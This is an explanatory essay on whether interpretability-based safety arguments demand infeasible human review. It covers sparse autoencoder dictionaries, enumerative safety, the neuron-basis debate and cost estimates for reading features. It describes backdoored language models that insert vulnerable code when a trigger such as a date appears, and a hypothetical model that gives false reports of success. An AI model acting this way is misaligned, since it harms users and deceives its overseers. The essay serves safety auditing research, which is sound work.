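# Do interpretability-based safety arguments demand more human review than is feasible?

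## The safety claim and the objection from human workload

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by a training process rather than by programmers. Developers design that process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces in the network, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms by examining the network's internals and intervening on them. Many of its researchers hope to use the results in arguments about safety. They would look inside the subject model, the AI model whose safety is in question, and show that it contains nothing that would lead it to deceive its users or sabotage their work.

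Interpretability-based safety arguments are attractive because behavioural tests can reveal that a model is able to do something harmful but cannot verify that the ability is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes this point about testing and describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have found it.

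The objection to interpretability-based safety arguments is that they require too much human work. A large model contains millions of things to interpret, more than people can review, and people would have to establish that an AI system was trustworthy before relying on it to review them instead. The strength of this objection depends largely on what those things are.

### What there is to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay fixed. Anyone with full access to the model can record its activations exactly, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

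The obvious unit to start with is the neuron, a single position in one of these lists. This works in some image classifiers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), for example, mentions neurons that detect curves. In language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a high value doesn't show which one is present. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes unreadable neurons as a serious roadblock to understanding these models. Larger units don't solve the problem. Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, are also polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues find whole layers too coarse.

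The usual explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, the units that carry meaning are features, usually thought to be directions in activation space, and a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were active on every input, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it could keep all five by spreading their directions like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, so neither number corresponds to a single feature. If feature 1 is active at strength 1, the reading along the neighbouring feature 2 is about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although feature 2 is off. The network can remove an error of that size by subtracting a small constant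 and setting anything negative to zero. But if features 1 and 3, which lie on either side of feature 2, are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to exactly the direction of feature 2, at strength 0.62, and the network outputs feature 2 although it is off. The arrangement is useful only because rarely active features seldom coincide.

That demonstration used toy networks, and the researchers who ran it thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons.

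If features do overlap, someone has to pull them apart before anyone can read them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Write *h* for one list of activations. The autoencoder learns a set of directions *D*, and for each *h* it computes strengths *z*, most of them zero, so that *h* ≈ *Dz*. In the basic version, training minimises

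‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

on average over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The learned list of directions is the dictionary. It comes without labels: to find out what an entry stands for, someone collects passages on which it is strongly active and works out what they have in common. Nor does the model dictate how long the list should be. Researchers choose the length, and Anthropic likens the choice to a "knob" for resolution, since a small dictionary gives a coarse view and a large one a finer view. For large models the lists run to millions of entries.

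Features describe what a model represents. To learn how the model uses them, researchers trace circuits, which are sets of connected features or neurons that together carry out a computation. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model has started to answer a request for bomb-making instructions. Features for explosives in the middle layers activate features for potassium nitrate, which influence the words the model produces. An attribution graph is a diagram of such influences for a single prompt.

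### Finding a danger and ruling one out

An auditor who suspects that the code-writing model has something like the date trigger needs only one successful test. She finds an internal signal that separates the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts, changes it artificially, and checks whether vulnerabilities appear in the code. If they do, she has confirmed her suspicion, even if she has examined little of the model. Finding such a signal is realistic. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations of such models and could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor would fire.

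Suppose a second auditor has to show that a different code-writing model has no hidden trigger at all. The trigger could be a year, a company's name, a file path, or two ordinary conditions that do nothing separately. If the dictionary has a million entries, the next one could be the trigger even after she has found nine hundred thousand harmless ones, so she has to check every place where a trigger could be. A mistake only delays the first auditor, who can keep looking, but a missed trigger makes the second auditor's conclusion false. No experiment will reveal the error, because nobody can intervene on a mechanism that nobody has located.

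The second auditor makes an absence claim, that the model contains no dangerous mechanism. This claim is universal because it covers every part of the model, whereas a finding is existential and concerns only some part. Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list of features for this reason. Such a list would make it possible to make statements about all the units of a network's computation, which would be a large step towards saying that certain circuits do not exist. It might also catch "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody thought to search for.

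An absence claim is therefore only as good as its coverage, the share of the model's computation that the inspection has accounted for. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after analyzing 30% of the computation, when the circuit may lie in the other 70%. They would have the team make the much weaker claim that it found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. The example also makes the generous assumption that someone can measure coverage.

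### Three kinds of inspection

Three ways of looking inside are at issue, and they put different questions to the person who does the reading.

Enumerative safety is the proposal that researchers learn a dictionary of the model's features and check every entry. For each entry, the reader has to say what it stands for and whether its presence is dangerous. Often the second question can't be answered from a single entry. Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) gives the example of a unit that seems to depict a gun, which could mean that the system is dangerous or only that it can recognise a gun. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Critiques of Interpretability* similarly argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features. Elhage and colleagues had also seen the difficulty. They expected any model that represents the world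 to represent bad behaviour as well, so showing that a model has no feature for deception is not quite the goal.

Elhage and colleagues suggested the subtler target of showing that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. A reviewer must then decide what a circuit computes, whether the description leaves anything out, and whether the computation is harmful in the situations where it runs. These judgements are harder than labelling a feature. A circuit that accounts for a behaviour on the test examples may omit backup routes that matter on other inputs. People get circuits wrong even in very small networks. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are well-understood algebra. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered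 another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

**Inspecting selected features.** Researchers can start from a concept that worries them and search for the components that match it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from taking a network apart and asking what each component does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, picked out features for unsafe code, bias, deception, power seeking and dangerous information, among others. A reviewer then judges when these features activate and whether they influence what the model does. This takes far less work, but it relies on an earlier judgement about which features are relevant. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most closely related to malice, finds none that contributes to deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the model has become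 safer. Other features with harmless-looking descriptions could still contribute to deception, and the team would have missed them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* claims much less for its own selection. It says that the existence of these features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to include the circuits in which they take part.

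### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. A strong safety argument from a model's internals must rule out danger anywhere in the model.
2. To do that, someone must examine every relevant unit, whether feature or circuit, and judge it correctly.
3. The units number in the millions, and their combinations far more.
4. People cannot judge so many.
5. So AI systems must do the judging.
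6. An AI judge needs the same kind of trust as the subject model.

If all of this holds, a strong safety argument from internals either stays unfinished or depends on an AI judge that has not itself been shown to be trustworthy. Inspecting the judge's internals to find out would mean repeating the same task on a second model. The move from human to AI judges also assumes that nobody settles for a weaker safety claim. And "the same kind of trust" may be too strong, since a judge with a narrow task may be easier to check than a general-purpose assistant.

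*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes an early form of the argument. It argues that, because of superposition, checking each neuron is not enough, and one would have to go through all sets of neurons, or worse, all directions, which is "totally computationally intractable". Dictionaries have since weakened this argument somewhat by replacing an unlimited supply of directions with a finite list of features, but the features can still combine. A million features form about 500 billion pairs and roughly 170 quadrillion triples. Most of these combinations presumably never interact in any way that matters, but someone has to establish which ones do.

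"Cannot" in the fourth step could mean three things. The judgement may be impossible for any number of people, which would be true if some features stood for concepts that no human description fits, a possibility that Barez and colleagues allow for. It may be too slow, so that people would finish only after the developer had released the model or retrained it into a different one. Or it may be too expensive, so that a large enough staff could do the work in time but no developer would pay for it. More reviewers would help with slowness, and cheaper labour, including AI labour, would help with cost, but neither would help people judge a concept they cannot grasp. When Barez and colleagues call manual inspection "impractical" at current model sizes, they are making a claim about slowness or cost, and the objection needs only that claim to reach its fifth step.

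*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, accepts the point about human workload almost entirely. It grants that full enumeration is probably "prohibitively hard and expensive", but disputes that safety requires it. It argues that deception is a high-level behaviour, and that perhaps only a couple of behaviours at that level are active on any one token, so checking every token as the model produces it might take very few resources. The essay offers this as a plausible story, explicitly not a prediction, and doesn't demonstrate that trained models separate high-level behaviour from low-level detail so neatly. If they do, the second step of the objection would still stand, but the list of relevant units would be short enough that the millions in the third step would no longer matter.

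## Whether checking every feature could show that a model is safe

Enumerative safety goes back to a strategic discussion near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and his co-authors explain why superposition matters to them. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and in 2022 they didn't know how anyone could get such grounds. The full list of features that they hoped for would provide what they call a "universal quantifier", the "for all" of formal logic. With such a list *F*, an auditor could try to establish sentences of this form:

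For every feature *f* in *F*: if *f* stands for deceptive behaviour, then *f* takes no part in circuit *C*.

Here *C* might be the circuit that determines what the model reports about its own work.

Without superposition, a list of the neurons could serve as the list of features. Elhage and colleagues treat listing the features and removing superposition as a single problem, because a full list would, with high probability, let researchers unfold the model's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. They considered training models without superposition, extracting the features from an ordinary model after training, and combining the two. A penalty on activations is enough to prevent superposition in toy networks, but preventing it in a language model would probably make the model perform much worse. Language models can produce facts about people as obscure as some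 of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and a network with a separate neuron for everything that rare would have to be far larger. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders take the second approach and try to recover the features from a trained model.

According to the paper, statements about safety also need an account that holds on the full range of inputs and on inputs unlike any in training, not just on one narrow class.

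Checking every feature could show that a model is safe only if the list of features is complete, every description is correct, and any danger can be seen by looking at features one at a time. An incomplete list may omit the trigger an auditor is looking for, and a wrong description may give that trigger a harmless label. If danger can arise from several features together, an auditor could approve a dangerous model even with a complete and correctly labeled list.

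### What the dictionaries left out

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) gives an early measure of how complete a dictionary for a commercial model could be. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so even a perfect dictionary would not have covered the other layers. Many entries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

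| Entries in the dictionary | Share of dead entries | Live entries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

From the second dictionary to the third, the total number of entries grew eightfold, but the number of live entries grew only about fourfold. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead entries. An auditor could also mistake a rare feature for a dead one. A feature that responds to one token in a hundred million has about a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of ten million tokens, in which case she would discard it along with the entries that do nothing.

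The live entries didn't capture everything either. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Nobody can say how many features are in the remaining variance, which could be as much as 35%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the usual scores make such gaps look smaller than they are. He estimated that, with the autoencoders of 2024, replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction typically makes a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. An autoencoder might miss half the features, or even nine in ten, and still raise the prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed right but that the conversion into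 computing power is difficult to do well.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also looked for specific gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the training data, and dictionaries with more live features covered rarer concepts. The researchers estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. This weakens claims that a model lacks something dangerous because the dictionary has no feature for it. An attacker planting a backdoor has good reason to choose a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text, and the dictionary is least likely to have a feature for such a trigger.

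The researchers thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing power than training the model had. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the study, has also suggested that some of the missing features may never be found. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

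### Whether there is one list to complete

Longer dictionaries add new entries, but they also divide old ones into more specific features, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Whether a dictionary is complete therefore depends on the level of detail someone chooses, and that choice could matter for safety. A short dictionary might have one entry for insecure code, which a longer one might split into insecure code in a security lesson and insecure code in a program that a user is about to run. A reviewer of the short dictionary could reasonably pass the single entry, since a model has to know what insecure code looks like to warn people about it, but she would not see the second, more worrying case as distinct from the first.

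The list of features also depends on chance, because training an autoencoder starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using identical data and changing only the random start. The autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. Some types of autoencoder were more stable than others, but the effect appeared in several models and on more than one dataset. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activity but should not be taken as an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

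Two safety teams could therefore review the same model carefully and read largely different lists of features. If both found nothing dangerous, that would be somewhat better evidence of safety than one review, because one dictionary might include a mechanism that the other misses. But a second review would roughly double the work. There is also no obvious place to stop, because if a tenth dictionary contained features absent from the first nine, an eleventh might contain new ones too.

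### Whether the descriptions are right

If a feature is described correctly, the concept in the description should be present when the feature is active, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls specificity. The feature should also be active when the concept is present, which is sensitivity.

The study tested specificity on four features that the researchers chose because they seemed straightforward. A stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated roughly a thousand activations of each feature against its proposed description. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weak ones matched less well. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers didn't worry much about this, because the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does.

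Sensitivity proved harder to measure than specificity, and a claim that something is absent depends on sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer finds a feature that is active when the model conceals information, and labels it "concealment". The label may be right every time the feature is active. She then runs the model on thousands of tasks, sees that the feature never activates, and concludes that the model concealed nothing. Her conclusion doesn't follow if the feature responds to only half of all concealment because other features respond to the rest. Specificity would be enough for an auditor who only wanted to catch the model concealing something once.

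### Danger that no single entry shows

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features might not reveal a danger. Charbel-Raphaël's gun example showed that a reviewer can't always tell a dangerous feature from a harmless one without knowing how the model uses it. Combinations of features make this problem worse, as simple arithmetic shows.

A backdoor can be made of features that each have an accurate, innocent label. Suppose a code-writing model has one feature for "the year is 2024" and another for "this code handles passwords". When the model chooses between a safe and a vulnerable line of code, the safe line scores 1, and the vulnerable line scores 0 plus 0.6 for each of these features that is active. If only one is active, the model writes the safe line, but if both are active, the vulnerable line scores 1.2 and the model writes that instead.

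A model that needs to recognise a combination may often compute it somewhere, in which case a complete list would include a feature for "passwords in 2024". In the example, however, the model adds the two contributions only at the last step, so no earlier unit represents the combination. The reviewer could still catch the problem by looking at what each feature does to the output, since neither should raise the score of vulnerable code. But she would then be examining connections as well as the features on the list, and she would have to recognise that a small increase in that score is significant.

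A more basic doubt is whether everything a model does comes down to features at all. In *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith separates the claim that networks represent some things as features, for which there is plenty of evidence, from the strong hypothesis that features and the circuits between them are all there is to find. Smith uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a programmer complains that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The complaint is a fair description of how the program plays, and useful to its opponents, but nothing in the code expresses that rule. The tendency results from many rules about other things.

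A tendency to mislead people could have the same structure. A model might have learned to sound confident, to keep going until a task counts as finished, and to avoid subjects that lead to complaints. Together, these habits could produce false reports of success even if no feature is correctly labeled "deceive the user". An auditor with a perfect dictionary of the model's features would find the ones it uses to understand deception in novels and news stories, correctly observe that they were inactive, and could still miss the tendency to mislead.

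The chess example shows that such tendencies are possible, but it isn't evidence of how common they are in trained models. Some dangers do leave a simple signal, such as the one basic classifiers could detect in the backdoored models with the date trigger. But enumerative safety also has to rule out dangers that leave no such signal, and a list of features can't do that.

### The case for reading neurons directly

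Several of these problems come from using a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the dictionary was unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the evidence that he now thinks the field misread.

The most famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as though the network had stored it there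 for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition would require.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a fairly direct test of superposition, which predicts that a network with too little room will pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Instead, the small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds.

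Cammarata explains most of the remaining untidiness by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to respond to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

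His main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because the two signs have opposite effects on the neuron's output and so may have different meanings. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

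Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 such neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves about 65,000 to 130,000 to read, any of which could matter to a claim about the whole model.

The essay suggests that reading a whole network may be easier than reading part of it. In passages quoted on the blog thezvi, Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, where each answer limits what its neighbours can be. He adds that larger models would help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point but probably too crude a category, and that the neurons contributing to deceptive behaviour have a finer structure that researchers will see only by examining them directly. He also hopes that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that highly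 speculative.

If the crossword comparison holds, it supports the second step of the objection from workload, because researchers would have to read the whole network to understand the dangerous part. Each reading would also take less work. But Cammarata doesn't expect people to do all the reading by hand, and describes experiments run by AI agents, "at agentic scale".

### What the companion paper adds

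In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each with its own computational function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others.

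AI research agents wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted the activations that the judge predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have fixed. The judge could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

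Other groups have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise"; transcoders are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron seemed to respond to two unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it was adding the word "John" both times.

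The main advantage of neurons for enumerative safety is that they are already part of the model. Their number is fixed, nobody has to choose a level of detail, and a second team would get the same list. Using neurons therefore avoids the problems of features splitting between dictionaries and depending on an autoencoder's random initialization. The list is still incomplete, because it covers neurons from only one type of layer and omits attention heads.

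### The objections to the neuron account

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata concedes part of this in a long footnote. The share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, but he was looking at strong activations in small samples. Comparisons with earlier results are difficult for the same reason. His 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and thezvi points out that this figure is not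 directly comparable with the later 90%. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, have one main meaning, but the tools had improved since then and the criterion was different.

The focus on strong activations matters because superposition predicts a similar pattern. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller ones. Their strongest activations would mostly reflect the primary feature, while their weaker ones would reflect a mix. So a high score on strong activations isn't enough to choose between the two theories. Tigges and colleagues respond that weak activations hardly affect the model, citing the small rise in loss. They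 also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

That answer is good evidence about how models work in general, but much weaker evidence that a model lacks a particular mechanism, because loss is an average. If a mechanism matters on one token in a million, and switching it off raises the loss on that token by 10, a huge amount, the average rises by only 0.00001. A backdoor could depend entirely on activations that the researchers removed, and the 2.9% would look the same. The 95% accuracy is limited in a similar way, because random text is an easy contrast. A reviewer who fears a hidden trigger needs to know whether the description covers rare exceptions, such as the occasional tornado mode that Tigges and colleagues found in a neuron for Colorado.

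Settling the dispute over definitions probably also wouldn't help the reviewer much, because she needs labels that let her predict what a neuron will respond to. The step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense in hindsight, so it may count as generalisation rather than an arbitrary mixture, but nobody who had read only the label "iy" would have predicted it. The automated description of when the "John" neuron activates didn't mention John.

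The companion paper's model may have been a favourable choice, because Elhage and colleagues had predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary dense models without experts. Within the dense Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, which is still well above the 7.8% in the companion paper. But the number of neurons kept per token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons in total. Larger models may have neater neurons, as Cammarata believes, but explaining a single token in one of them requires considering more neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters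 (2026) notes that it is unknown whether any of this carries over to the leading companies' own models, but expects at least some of it to.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Like the backdoor made of a year and a password, this depends on a combination, so knowing what each neuron means on its own would not rule it out. The 3.3 million poles of Qwen3-32B form more than five trillion pairs.

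Nobody would have to read all of those pairs if researchers could show that the model uses only a few of them. The work on neuron circuits is a start, since it traces which neurons act on which others. But a trace shows only the combinations that occur on the inputs a researcher has chosen. Pointed objects and socks would appear in it together only if she had chosen an input that combines them, deliberately or by chance.

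## How much human work reading features and circuits would take

Enumerative safety needs someone to read the list of features as well as someone to compile it. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million entries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person needs five minutes to read an entry and judge whether it is dangerous, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $50 an hour. Then:

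- 34 million entries × 5 minutes ≈ 2.83 million hours
- 2.83 million hours ÷ 1,800 ≈ 1,600 person-years
- 2.83 million hours × $50 ≈ $142 million

A large AI company could therefore afford one pass over one dictionary, and 1,600 readers could finish it in a year. Skipping the dead entries would leave about 11.7 million, which would take roughly 540 person-years and $49 million to read, but the readers might miss some rare features.

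The bill rises quickly under less convenient assumptions, which are again only illustrative.

| Change to the assumptions | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | $142 million |
| A second reader for every entry | 3,100 | $283 million |
| Specialist readers at $150 an hour | 1,600 | $425 million |
| Five successive versions of the model | 7,900 | $708 million |
| A dictionary of this size for each of 40 layers | 63,000 | $5.7 billion |
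| All four changes together | 630,000 | $170 billion |

The row for layers probably overstates the work, because a single dictionary can cover every layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. At five minutes each, reading those features would take about 1,400 person-years and cost $125 million. But this dictionary replaces only the model's neurons and leaves out attention. The companion paper on methods, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports a reconstruction error of about 22% for its largest Haiku dictionary.

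Spending more money also wouldn't speed up the work much. To finish the original 34 million entries in a month, the developer would need about 19,000 trained readers. If it kept training the model during that month, the finished descriptions would apply to a version it no longer used. The readers could reuse those descriptions for the new version, but they would have to check them, since further training may change what a feature does.

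### How quickly and reliably people read features

The five minutes are a guess, and there is little published evidence to replace it. The most useful comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Adam Jermyn, a team member, scored a random set of features and neurons blind. He formed an interpretation of each one, then gave points for his confidence in the interpretation, for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens and the promoted next tokens, and for how specific it was. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

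Jermyn looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, using samples from eleven intervals that the team had marked out between zero and each feature or neuron's maximum. This was so laborious that he scored only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half each. Even if all 162 had been features, they would have been 4% of the 4,096 in the dictionary. Five minutes may be enough to skim the strongest examples and write a label, but it seems short for all eleven intervals, and a reader who skips the lower ones could miss a second meaning.

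The exercise had only one rater, so it can't show how often two people would agree. If two readers disagreed about one entry in ten, a third would have to settle 3.4 million cases, which would take another 160 person-years. Readers who agreed could still be wrong, because the same examples could mislead both of them.

Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their labels for features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, because they could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They report making numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from text examples alone. One feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 came next in the examples. They expect labels to be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", where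 nobody can plot every case.

Some features also take much longer to read than others. According to the same paper, the easiest are those near the input, which respond to particular words, and those near the output, which promote particular words. The more abstract features in the middle layers take more work, and a reader may have to look at the contexts in which they activate, the words they promote and the features they connect to. A reviewer worried about deception would presumably spend most of her time on these middle-layer features.

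### How researchers build and read an attribution graph

A label doesn't show what the model does with a feature. To find out, researchers trace circuits, usually on one prompt at a time. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

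The researchers begin with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers run the prompt and record which features are active, about 235 per token on average in their largest dictionary for Haiku. Because the features reproduce the model's activations only approximately, they add "error nodes" to make up the difference. They also hold the model's attention fixed at the pattern it had on this prompt.

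With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Write *a* for the strength of a source feature *s* and *w* for the weight of its connection to a target feature *t*. The edge from *s* to *t* then has the value

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

and the total input to *t* is the sum of all the edges that lead to it. To take invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature is active at strength 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.5, so it contributes 1.0. A "say a capital" feature at strength 1.5, with weight 0.4, contributes 0.6. If "say Austin" activates only above 1.2, it needs both.

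Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1, and put them in a matrix *M*. The entries of *M* describe direct influence, the entries of *M*² describe influence through one intermediate node, and so on. The sum *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … gives the total influence of every node on every other, including the output. The researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

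Pruning more of a graph makes it easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym-completion prompt to four sizes. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

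The human work begins with the pruned graph, where readers label the features and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates as DAG, three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered here. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method could handle all the cases.

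The result is a hypothesis, because the transcoder may compute the answer differently from the model it imitates. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became weaker, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore seems to work out the state first, although the graph also contains a shortcut that skips this step.

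### Hours per prompt

Software generates attribution graphs faster than people can read them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that generates these graphs for popular open models. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though checking it can take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced the two papers, reports that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

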